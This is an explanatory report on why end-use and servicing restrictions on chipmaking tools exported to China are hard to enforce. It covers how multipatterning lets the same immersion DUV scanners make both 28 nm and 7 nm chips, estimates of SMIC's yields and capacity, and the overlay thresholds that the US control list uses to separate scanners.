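# Why end-use and servicing restrictions on chipmaking tools are hard to enforce

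## Chipmaking tools and the rules on exporting them

Chipmaking tools, also called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, are the machines that turn silicon discs into computer chips. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of them, and those countries' governments limit what the companies may sell to China. The limits are meant to keep China from making the most advanced chips, especially those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), while leaving the large trade in tools for older chips mostly alone. Because many machines can make both kinds of chip, some rules depend on what a factory does with a machine, and others forbid engineers to service machines that a factory already owns.

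### From wafer to chip

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon, in factories called fabs. A fab builds a chip in layers, each with its own pattern of transistor parts or wiring, and repeats much the same steps for each one. A deposition tool first covers the wafer with a thin film of material, such as an insulator or a metal. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive material called resist, and a lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the layer's pattern onto it. A developer dissolves the resist in the places the pattern marks out, an etching tool removes the film exposed there, and cleaning tools wash off the leftover resist and debris. Inspection tools find defects and measure whether the new pattern lines up with the one underneath. An advanced chip needs hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment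 Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

Chipmakers sort their processes into generations called nodes and name each one by a length, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The length once matched a real part of the transistor, but it no longer measures any one feature and is best read as a label. A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more densely. Cars and household appliances run largely on chips from 28 nm and older nodes, and AI chips need something like 7 nm or better.

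Lithography gets most of the political attention because it does the most to determine how fine a chip's patterns can be. The newest machines print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, prints with 193 nm light through water. Fabs can get finer features from these scanners by multipatterning, which means forming one layer of the chip in several patterning steps.

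The other large toolmakers have their own specialities. Applied Materials, in the United States, is strongest in deposition; Lam Research, also American, in etching; KLA, the third big American firm, in inspection and measurement. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells machines that coat and develop resist, along with deposition, etching and cleaning tools. These five and Advantest, a Japanese maker of test equipment, are the six largest suppliers in the world by revenue, as the Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Chinese toolmakers are small beside them. CSIS found that in 2023 they supplied 3.2% of the world's equipment by value and 9.6% of what customers in China bought, nearly all of it for older nodes. (The research firm Bernstein put the second figure nearer 15%.)

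IAPS attributes 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab to its tools, which range in price from $5–10 million for an ordinary machine to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner. A fab needs every kind of machine in the sequence, so a country that makes only one kind still supplies something essential.

### Why governments restrict the tools

The United States also restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the tool controls largely serve to protect those restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, explained in the preamble to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that production inside China is "another means to obtain" the chips that American companies may not sell there. BIS fears that China would use the chips to modernise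 its military, design and test weapons, and run mass surveillance.

Analysts disagree about how well the tool controls have worked. IAPS calls them highly effective and expects Chinese production of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1–2% of what US companies produce, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the controls. CSIS is more cautious, concluding that the controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms at different times. It notes that China set out to replace foreign tools years before the modern controls began.

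Enforcement depends more on how much of the trade the United States chose to leave open. CSIS traces the policy of selling China older tools and withholding advanced ones back at least to a 2002 government review, and neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration abandoned it. BIS likewise describes its current controls as calibrated to restrict the production of advanced-node chips (roughly, logic and memory chips beyond certain technical thresholds) without much disruption to ordinary commerce. It concedes in the same preamble that calibrated controls "tend to be more complex than broader controls". Enforcing them often requires knowing what a particular fab produces, which would be unnecessary under a flat ban on selling chipmaking tools to China.

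### Four kinds of US rule

The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They mostly work by requiring a licence, which BIS usually presumes it will refuse if the fab is Chinese-owned. The rules differ in what triggers the requirement. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, sorted the controls of the time into those based on a list of technologies and those based on the end use or end user. Another kind, which limits what American people and companies may do, has applied to chipmaking since October 2022.

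A *list-based control* depends on what the item is. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which describes items in technical terms. If a tool matches an entry marked for China, exporting it there requires a licence, whoever the buyer is. A manufacturer knows whether its machine fits an entry such as the one from 2022, quoted by BIS in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), that covered deposition machines able to fill a gap with cobalt or tungsten from the bottom up and leave no void or seam wider than 3 nm.

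An *end-user control* depends on who receives the item. Its main instrument is the Entity List, a register of companies and institutions to which exporters may not ship specified goods without a licence. BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. CSIS records that the SMIC entry singled out items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, so exporters had to consider the tool and the node as well as the recipient.

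An *end-use control* depends on what the buyer will do with an item. The main one for chipmaking is section 744.23 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. A seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer within a country any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, if it knows at the time that the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. If the seller does not know which node the facility runs, it needs a licence only for the chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technical data listed in the electronics section of the control list. A separate paragraph covers goods that will be used to build chipmaking tools in China.

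BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that shipments to a certain customer carry an unacceptable risk of ending up in a forbidden use. Exporters call this an "is-informed" letter, and it creates a licence requirement without the delay of writing a rule. In April 2026 the Commerce Department used such letters to stop some shipments to two fabs of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, because officials believed the fabs might make the country's most sophisticated chips. Reuters reported this in a story that The Standard in Hong Kong ran as *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA were believed to be among the recipients.

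The *US-person control* governs people and companies, even where the EAR do not cover the machine itself. Section 744.6 (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*) requires a US person to get a licence before authorising the shipment of such a machine to a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced-node chips, delivering it there, or servicing it there. An American engineer working for a Chinese repair company would therefore need a licence to fix a foreign-made etching machine in such a fab, but an American doing the same job for ASML would not, because the section exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied countries.

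One sale can fall under several of these rules. Suppose a US company wants to sell an etching machine to a fab in Shanghai. Its compliance staff would first compare the machine with the control list. If an entry fits, the company needs a licence no matter what the fab produces. If no entry fits, the company may still need a licence because the buyer is on the Entity List. Even if the buyer is not listed, the company needs a licence for the machine and any later spare parts if the fab runs a 7 nm process. Building the machine abroad does not necessarily remove the requirement, because foreign direct product rules extend US licensing to some foreign-made goods that companies produce with US technology, software or tools. BIS aims those rules at particular combinations of item, destination and user. Even where they do not apply, an American engineer at a Chinese repair company would still need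 permission to service the machine.

The advanced-node provisions of Section 744.23 do not apply to shipments for companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, because stricter end-user rules already cover those companies. This exclusion removes some of the overlap between the rules.

### The rules since 2022

Before 2022 the list was much shorter. Khan's survey from October 2020 shows that it covered EUV scanners and some deposition and ion-implanting machines for China, but no etching, inspection or measurement tools. The most consequential restriction of that period came in July 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, cancelled the licence for an EUV scanner that SMIC had ordered.

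BIS set up the present framework on 7 October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule added list entries for AI chips and for tools essential to advanced-node production, created the end-use control in section 744.23, and extended the US-person control to chipmaking. The October 2023 rule moved the tool entries into older categories and added further machines. It also defined advanced-node chips in the EAR, widened the tool controls from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo, and introduced the exemption for Americans who work for allied companies.

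The Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted exports of chipmaking tools. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023. The Dutch government began requiring export licenses for the more capable immersion DUV scanners in September 2023 and for two older models a year later. CSIS notes that these measures never entirely matched the American ones but kept Dutch and Japanese companies from simply filling the orders that US firms had to refuse. The Dutch and Japanese controls apply mainly to listed items. One commenter on the October 2022 rule complained to BIS that no ally had imposed similar end-use controls on its own nationals. BIS responded by describing how it had eased the American rule and did not dispute the complaint.

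In December 2024 BIS added more tools to the list and wrote new foreign direct product rules for tools. On the same day it added a large batch of companies to the Entity List, partly in response to exporters who had been asking which fabs make advanced-node chips. This was a fairly important change because when BIS names a company, exporters no longer have to work out for themselves what its fabs produce.

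Nothing since then has replaced the framework for tools. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 came closest. It would extend end-user controls to companies at least half owned by listed entities. The rule addresses a weakness in the controls, since IAPS reports that Huawei, the Chinese technology group, has used sprawling networks of affiliated companies to obtain immersion DUV scanners. But BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

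The other recent rules are mainly about chips. The newest, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It shows that BIS still believes in end-use controls. The rule expressly covers a data centre that switches to a forbidden use after the chips have arrived, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). For tools, the visible changes of 2026 have come through letters like those about Hua Hong. Reuters notes that the restrictions in such letters have not always become regulations under the Trump administration, so published rules no longer fully describe what a toolmaker may ship. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would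 bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### What a data sheet can settle

A rule based on a tool's specifications can be checked before the tool leaves the factory. The seller and the licensing officer can read the same figures, and engineers can test them, without knowing what the buyer intends. An end-use control requires the seller to judge, when the tool ships, what a fab will do with a machine that may run for decades.

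Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai shows how that judgement can go out of date. The website of Huali, the group's contract chipmaking business, lists the plant's technology as 28/22 nm, which would make it an older-node fab. But Reuters's sources said that research on a 7 nm process began there in 2025 and that Huali planned to be able to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. A company that sold Fab 6 a machine for 28 nm work in, say, 2023 could have filled in every form truthfully.

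One commenter on the October 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese chipmakers might resell tools, or whole production lines, to firms that make military products, and doubted that the US government could control the use of equipment after it reached China. BIS replied that its rules already required authorisation for such transfers, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site. This reply addresses the legal question better than the practical one of finding out how the tools are used. A tool's use after export may differ from what the buyer declared, even though its technical specifications will normally still match the data sheet.

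## How one tool can make both older and advanced chips

The same immersion DUV scanner can print patterns for both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, so a fab can move to the finer chips without buying a scanner with finer optics. For the finer chips, the fab relies on multipatterning, which adds steps, slows output and makes more chips defective, but SMIC has been willing to accept these drawbacks.

### What one exposure can print

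Much of a chip's pattern consists of parallel lines. Engineers describe how tightly the lines sit by their pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. Half of that distance, the half-pitch, is the width of a line when the lines and the gaps are equally wide. The Rayleigh criterion, which ASML sets out in its introduction to lithography, gives the smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in a single exposure:

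half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens can collect. It cannot exceed 1 for a lens working in air, but the water in an immersion scanner raises it to 1.35. The coefficient k1 covers the rest of the process, including the resist, the mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and the angles at which light strikes the mask. Physics rules out a k1 below 0.25, and printing gets less reliable as a fab approaches that value. With a k1 of 0.28, an immersion DUV scanner gives

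0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

or a pitch of 80 nm. This matches the data sheet for a widely used model, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, which lists a resolution of 40 nm, or 38 nm with lighting that suits lines running in one direction. Even at the physical limit of 0.25, the pitch would be about 71 nm.

The tightest wiring on a 28 nm chip has a pitch of around 90 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. A dry scanner, which uses the same light without the water, could not, because its smallest pitch would be about 116 nm with a typical aperture of 0.93 and the same k1. A 28 nm fab therefore has an ordinary reason to buy immersion scanners. ASML's current immersion models all have the 1.35 aperture, so none has optics good enough for 28 nm chips but too coarse for 7 nm ones. The models differ mainly in speed and in overlay, the error with which a scanner aligns one pattern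 on top of another.

### How fabs get below the limit

The usual way to halve the pitch is self-aligned double patterning. Starting from the 80 nm pitch above, it works like this:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching tool trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers everything with a film 20 nm thick, including the sides of the lines.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces by cutting straight down. The film on the sides of the lines stays, as thin walls called spacers.
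4. Another etch removes the original lines. Each has left two spacers behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. A final etch transfers the pattern of the spacers into the layer underneath.

For quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the process, using the spacers as the starting lines. It trims them to 10 nm, deposits a 10 nm film and gets a pitch of 20 nm. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* describes the whole sequence as one lithography step and two spacer depositions. Starting from the scanner's best pitch of 76 nm, the fab gets 19 nm. chentfred's *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning* gives the same figure for the technique.

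The fab uses the scanner again after that first exposure. Spacers form continuous lines, but a circuit needs lines with gaps, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures. A layer of quadruple-patterned wiring may need three exposures in all. Fabs can also split a dense pattern between two masks, printing and etching the first part before the second.

These techniques originated outside China. Nikon Precision's *Intel and Nikon Litho Specialists Discuss Overlay Matching and Edge Placement Error* summarises a talk in which Intel's lithography director described a similar progression. Intel used single immersion exposures at 22 nm, halved the pitch at 14 nm and planned to quarter it at 10 nm. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, also reached 7 nm without EUV, by quadruple patterning.

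The Kirin 9030, a recent Huawei phone processor, shows how the methods combine. SMIC made it with N+3, the third version of its 7 nm process. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open the chip and measured its layers.

| Part of the chip | Pitch | How SMIC probably made it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning from lines 128 nm apart |
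| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Next two wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Fifth to seventh wiring layers | 80–82 nm | Near the limit of a single exposure |
| Eighth to twelfth wiring layers | 128–148 nm | Single exposure |

A 28 nm production line could easily make several of the advanced chip's upper layers. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, are among the chip's finest features, but they start as lines 128 nm apart, which is coarser than the wiring of a 28 nm chip. Deposition and etching then do all the shrinking.

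### Why overlay, etching and deposition set the limit

When a fab uses several steps to make one layer, its main difficulty is aligning them. Suppose it interleaves two exposures to make lines at a 40 nm pitch, with lines and gaps each meant to be 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 2.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 22.5 nm. Wires that are too close together can short-circuit or slow each other's signals.

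Self-aligned patterning avoids that overlay error because each line sets the position of the spacers that form on it, but the error returns when the fab cuts the lines. At a 20 nm pitch, a cut has to remove a line 10 nm wide without touching the neighbouring lines 10 nm away on either side. The ideal cut is 20 nm wide, which leaves a margin of 5 nm in each direction. An overlay error of 2.5 nm uses up half of that margin, and errors in line width and roughness use up more. Engineers call the combined error edge placement error, and the margin for it is now a few nanometres, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up*.

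ASML specifies an overlay of 1.6 nm or better for the NXT:1980Di when a wafer returns to the same machine, and 2.5 nm when it moves between matched machines. The error is larger on real wafers because they warp and stretch. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Announces Holistic Lithography Product Suite for The 7/5 Nanometer Node* reports that ASML offered an overlay of 2.5 nm on actual products in a package of tools for 7 and 5 nm chips. So the NXT:1980Di can pattern these chips, but with little room for error. Regulators have used overlay to draw legal lines because it distinguishes immersion scanners better than resolution does.

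Deposition and etching also add errors. If the film in the double-patterning example comes out 21 nm thick instead of 20 nm, the distances between neighbouring spacers alternate between 41 and 39 nm. Engineers call this pitch walking, and a second round of spacers makes it worse. Ahmad and Wagner found signs of these difficulties in the Kirin chip. The wires in its lowest layer alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, and their trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in the two layers above.

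### Running a tool below its maximum

A scanner that can make advanced chips keeps that capability when a fab uses it for 28 nm chips, which are easier to make, because nothing in the machine is locked or removed. The fab writes the recipe for each batch of wafers, the instructions that specify the mask, light dose, illumination shape, focus and alignment measurements. It also decides how many times a wafer returns to the scanner for another exposure.

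For a critical 28 nm layer, the recipe might call for one exposure at close to full speed, on whichever scanner is free. For a critical 7 nm layer, the fab might measure more alignment marks on each wafer and use the same scanner for every exposure, even though this creates queues. A single machine could in principle do both jobs on the same day. ASML markets a faster model, the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, for layers just above the most sensitive ones in "both advanced and mature semiconductor nodes".

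A product's label can mislead in the same way. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, point to an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm production by multipatterning. It was built in China, but the physics is the same. (Here "28 nm" describes what the machine can do comfortably in one exposure.)

Other kinds of tool are at least as flexible:

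- **Etching.** A plasma etching machine removes material at a rate and angle that depend on its gases, pressure, electrical power and running time. A fab can use one to cut trenches for 28 nm wiring or, with another recipe, to form spacers. The 7 nm work demands better uniformity across the wafer and more passes through the machine.
- **Deposition.** Atomic layer deposition builds up a film in repeated cycles, each adding a fraction of a nanometre, so the number of cycles sets the thickness. A machine that deposits insulating films for 28 nm transistors may also be able to deposit spacer films, though fabs often prefer to dedicate a chamber to one material.
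- **Inspection and measurement.** A fab can run an optical inspection tool quickly at low sensitivity, or slowly to find smaller defects. It can measure overlay at a few points on a sample of wafers, or at many points on nearly all of them.

Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes CSIS researchers, who heard from industry sources that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had legally obtained etching, deposition and inspection equipment of the sort SMIC needed for 7 nm chips. The firms had told the American sellers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. The sellers could not have disproved that claim by examining the machines.

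However, to convert a 28 nm line to 7 nm, a fab needs more than new recipes. It needs more etching and deposition capacity for the extra steps, some tools that a 28 nm process doesn't use, and engineers who can make the whole sequence work. Its scanners also produce fewer finished wafers, because each wafer needs more scanner time.

### What SMIC has made

According to Fedasiuk and Torres, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without owning an EUV machine. Huawei returned to advanced phone processors in late 2023 with chips made on N+2, SMIC's second version of its 7 nm process. When Huawei released a laptop in 2025, reports from China said it had a 5 nm SMIC chip. LaPedus recounts in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that the analysis firm TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was made with N+2.

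N+3 is the closest SMIC has come to 5 nm in a product on sale. TechInsights (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030 but judged it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Consistent with this, Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android processors of three years earlier and uses a good deal more power than current rivals.

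Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with one more version of its own, but only by extending quadruple patterning to more layers, which would require more masks and increase overlay error. They also report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the Chinese government's direction. That would help explain how Hua Hong's Fab 6, nominally a 28/22 nm plant, began working on 7 nm.

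SMIC doesn't publish its yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work), and outside estimates vary widely. LaPedus quotes Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who in 2025 put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 60–70%, up from less than 40% in late 2023. Chip engineers quoted by Asia Times had earlier suggested 50%. CSIS used a figure of 20% for Huawei's AI chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that four out of five AI chips SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon miss their specifications.

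Chip size may explain much of this disagreement. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and if defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially with area. If a 140 mm² phone processor, roughly the size of the Kirin 9030, has a yield of 65%, the same density of defects would give a yield of about 29% for a 400 mm² chip and 13% for a 665 mm² one. Epoch AI, a research group, gives 665 mm² as the approximate size of each of the two main pieces of silicon in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. Huawei reduced this to about 400 mm² for the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. So SMIC could have a good yield on phone chips and a very low one on AI chips from the same production line. These estimates don't count the imperfect AI chips that Huawei can still sell with the faulty parts switched off.

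There is less public evidence about N+3. 3DTested quotes TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring. No published yield measurement has yet confirmed or refuted this.

### Where the 5 nm cost and yield figures come from

Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, write that SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. They cite a 28 March 2025 news item on the hardware site TechPowerUp. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) carried much the same story that day and credited it to Wccftech, which had reproduced a post from two days earlier by a user of the social network X. The cost estimate therefore seems to rest on very little evidence.

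The same range had appeared about a year earlier, but it described prices. The Financial Times reported that SMIC was charging 40–50% more than TSMC for its 5 nm and 7 nm products, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. SMIC's prices are a poor guide to its costs because Huawei cannot buy from TSMC. The 2025 claim may be independent of the earlier one, or it may repeat the same number with "price" changed to "cost".

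The 20% yield is harder to trace. TrendForce gives SMIC's 5 nm yield as one-third of TSMC's, while Wccftech gives it as 33%, which is a different claim. If TSMC's yield were 60%, one-third of it would be 20%, so the figure might have come from that calculation. It also resembles Sankar's 2025 estimate of less than 20% for a "5.5nm" pilot line. A company is still working out the process on a pilot line, so the yield there is a bad basis for forecasting mass production.

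TrendForce and Wccftech describe the cost of a wafer, but the cost of each working chip also depends on yield. If SMIC's wafer costs 45% more and yields a third as many working chips, each working chip costs more than four times as much. This fits better with the engineers in Asia Times, who thought 5 nm chips made without EUV could cost several times more than those made with it. On these figures, "40 to 50 percent more expensive" badly understates the extra cost per chip, though a government determined to have the chips may pay it anyway.

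### How many wafers the scanners could expose

Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate how many advanced wafers China's scanners could support. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion scanner sales, or about 90 machines, though the number could be somewhat different if that share refers to revenue rather than machines. They assume each scanner can make at most 2.4 million passes a year, where a pass is one exposure of one wafer. They conclude that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts (wafers that enter production).

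ASML's launch announcement, as carried by EEJournal, gives the NXT:1980Di's speed as 275 wafers an hour. Multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the ceiling, which assumes that the scanner never stops. Allowing for ASML's advertised uptime of 97% barely changes the result, but uptime measures only whether the machine is available. An available scanner still loses time waiting for wafers, changing masks, running test wafers and repeating failed exposures. ASML says its latest immersion models have shown they can exceed 6,000 wafers a day, which is best read as what is possible. For a working fab, 3,000 to 4,000 a day is a reasonable assumption.

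The number of immersion exposures per wafer is less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, with a dozen or so critical layers needing two to four exposures each. Many of the other steps can run on cheaper dry scanners. In about 2014 Martin van den Brink, a senior ASML executive, predicted 34 immersion steps for a 7 nm chip, in an article quoted on a web forum under the title *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. He was promoting EUV at the time, so he had reason to make the alternative look laborious. But SMIC's N+3 is more demanding than the early 7 nm processes he had in mind, so 50 may be closer. A pessimistic extreme is 100, which would mean that nearly every step used an immersion scanner.

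| Passes per scanner per day | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafer starts per year from 90 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 6,600 (the theoretical ceiling) | 34 | 6.4 million |
| 4,000 | 34 | 3.9 million |
| 4,000 | 50 | 2.6 million |
| 3,000 | 100 | 1.0 million |

More realistic assumptions cut the result by 40% to 85%, from "several million" wafers a year to between one and four million. A sensible middle value is 2.6 million, or about 220,000 a month, which is still far more than anyone thinks China makes.

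Estimates of actual output also differ. Sankar put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month in 2025. SemiAnalysis, in its study of Huawei's Ascend production, expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's output of advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers and reported a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*. Even 60,000 a month is barely a quarter of what the middle row of the calculation would allow.

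The gap exists largely because the calculation assumes that all 90 scanners work on 7 nm chips, when many went to other fabs and other jobs. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, also depends on immersion multipatterning and may reach 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026. If only a fifth of the scanners worked on 7 nm chips, the middle estimate would fall to about 44,000 wafers a month, close to what SemiAnalysis expected for the end of 2025. The share of scanners that fabs assign to advanced chips therefore affects the estimate more than uptime does, and it is much harder for outsiders to observe.

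SMIC's advanced capacity is nonetheless scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this scarcity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Yield, other tools and competition from older chips could all contribute to it. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Moving a scanner to 7 nm work would therefore probably mean giving up paying business elsewhere.

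Making advanced chips would not take many scanners, however. Fedasiuk and Torres report that in 2026 Huawei wants 1.6 million logic dies, the main pieces of silicon in its AI chips. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer. If only 20% of them work, Huawei needs about 100,000 wafers a year. Under the middle assumptions, one scanner can handle about 29,000 wafers a year, so three or four scanners would be enough. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, Huawei would need about ten. A real production line would need more, to cover breakdowns and queues. Still, if 95% of the scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024 were never used for advanced chips, the remaining four or five could come close to meeting Huawei's 2026 target.

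## Drawing the line by a tool's specifications, and upgrades that cross it

The US control list treats two of ASML's immersion scanners differently because of a 0.2 nm difference in how accurately they align patterns. If US rules apply to the sale, the NXT:2000i, which aligns patterns to within 1.4 nm, needs a licence for any buyer in China. The NXT:1980i, at 1.6 nm, needs one under the list only if the buyer is a Footnote 5 company. Applying such a rule takes only a data sheet. But both machines can pattern 7 nm chips, and a fab may be able to improve the NXT:1980i after delivery.

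### How the list describes a tool

Entry 3B001 on the Commerce Control List, which falls under electronics production and test equipment, describes particular kinds of machine. Many of its paragraphs define a machine by its hardware. One paragraph in the BIS rule of December 2024 covers a dry-etching machine if its power supply can pulse, its valves switch gases in less than 300 milliseconds, and the plate that holds the wafer has at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Other paragraphs depend on purpose, such as the one for machines "designed for" coating wafers with EUV resist. An inspector can count temperature elements but may need the manufacturer's records to find out what a machine was designed for.

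For scanners, the list uses performance. A scanner that prints with light of 193 nm or longer falls under 3B001 if it meets two tests. The first is resolution, which the rule calls the minimum resolvable feature size:

minimum resolvable feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

This is the Rayleigh criterion with the process coefficient fixed at 0.25, its physical limit. A scanner meets the test if the result is 45 nm or less. An immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 gets about 36 nm and meets the test, while a dry scanner with an aperture of 0.93 gets about 52 nm and does not. To reach 45 nm with 193 nm light, a scanner needs an aperture of at least 1.07, which no lens working in air can have, so the test in effect separates immersion scanners, which use water, from dry ones.

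A government can bring a whole class of machines under control without changing the headline limit, by lowering K, a coefficient in a technical note. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some 40 countries, has used the same 45 nm limit with a K of 0.35. That puts the same immersion scanner at 50 nm, so the limit doesn't cover it.

The second test distinguishes among immersion scanners by their "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine aligns a pattern with one it printed earlier. A chuck is the table that holds the wafer. ASML's scanners have two, and a wafer lines up best when it returns to the same one. BIS added two overlay bands to the list in October 2023. In December 2024 it moved the second band to a new entry, 3B993, without changing its scope.

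| Dedicated chuck overlay | Entry | ASML models, with published overlay | When the entry requires a licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | 3B001 | NXT:2000i (1.4 nm) and later models | Always |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | 3B993 | NXT:1980i (1.6 nm), NXT:1970i (about 2.0 nm) | When the sale involves a Footnote 5 company |
| Above 2.40 nm | 3B991 | Older immersion scanners | Not under this entry alone |

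Regulators probably chose the 1.50 nm limit because it lies halfway between the figures for the 1980i and the 2000i. It doesn't correspond to any physical threshold. Going from 1.6 to 1.4 nm gains a fab only 0.2 nm, or 4% of the 5 nm margin it has when cutting lines at a 20 nm pitch. That gain helps yield, but it doesn't determine whether a machine can make 7 nm chips.

The rule also leaves some discretion in how overlay is measured. The limit applies to a machine's maximum overlay value, but the technical note defines overlay without specifying how to test it, including how many wafers to measure or over what period. Exporters presumably rely on the manufacturer's guaranteed figure, although an individual machine may perform better.

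ASML builds its scanners in the Netherlands, so Dutch law usually determines whether they ship. American law can also apply to the middle band. A foreign-made machine is normally outside the EAR if US content makes up only a small share of its value, but in October 2023 BIS set the permitted share at zero for middle-band scanners that will make advanced logic chips. Machines are exempt from this rule if the country they come from has put them on its own control list. Japan and the Netherlands now both list these scanners, so the exemption appears to cover both countries. The Dutch list requires a licence for a 1980i whoever the Chinese buyer is, which makes it stricter on paper than the American entry for the same machine.

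### Why BIS moved seven kinds of tool

Until December 2024, 3B001 covered both bands of scanner and many other machines. That month, BIS moved seven kinds of tool to 3B993, citing their "node-agnostic nature and established usage" in making older chips.

| Kind of tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| High-aspect-ratio etching | Cuts holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide into insulating material |
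| Radical-assisted deposition | Fills narrow gaps with an insulating film, using reactive particles generated away from the wafer |
| Batch deposition | Deposits a similar film on a stack of wafers at once |
| Immersion scanners in the middle overlay band | Print patterns |
| Vacuum annealing | Heats metal until it flows and closes up voids |
| Copper cleaning | Removes residue and copper oxide before the next copper layer |
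| Dry oxide cleaning | Removes oxide from a surface without liquids |

BIS now reserves 3B001 for tools used exclusively for advanced nodes or designed specifically for them. It judged that the tools in 3B993 also enable advanced production but have legitimate uses in making older chips, and so "do not warrant" a countrywide licence requirement or a presumption of refusal. BIS added a third entry, 3B994, on the same day for much the same reason. It covers some ion implanters and some optical instruments that measure the three-dimensional shape of transistors, and BIS said it would continually review the entry.

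The word "exclusively" doesn't describe scanners well, because a fab could also run 28 nm wafers on an NXT:2000i, though it would be paying for accuracy it didn't need.

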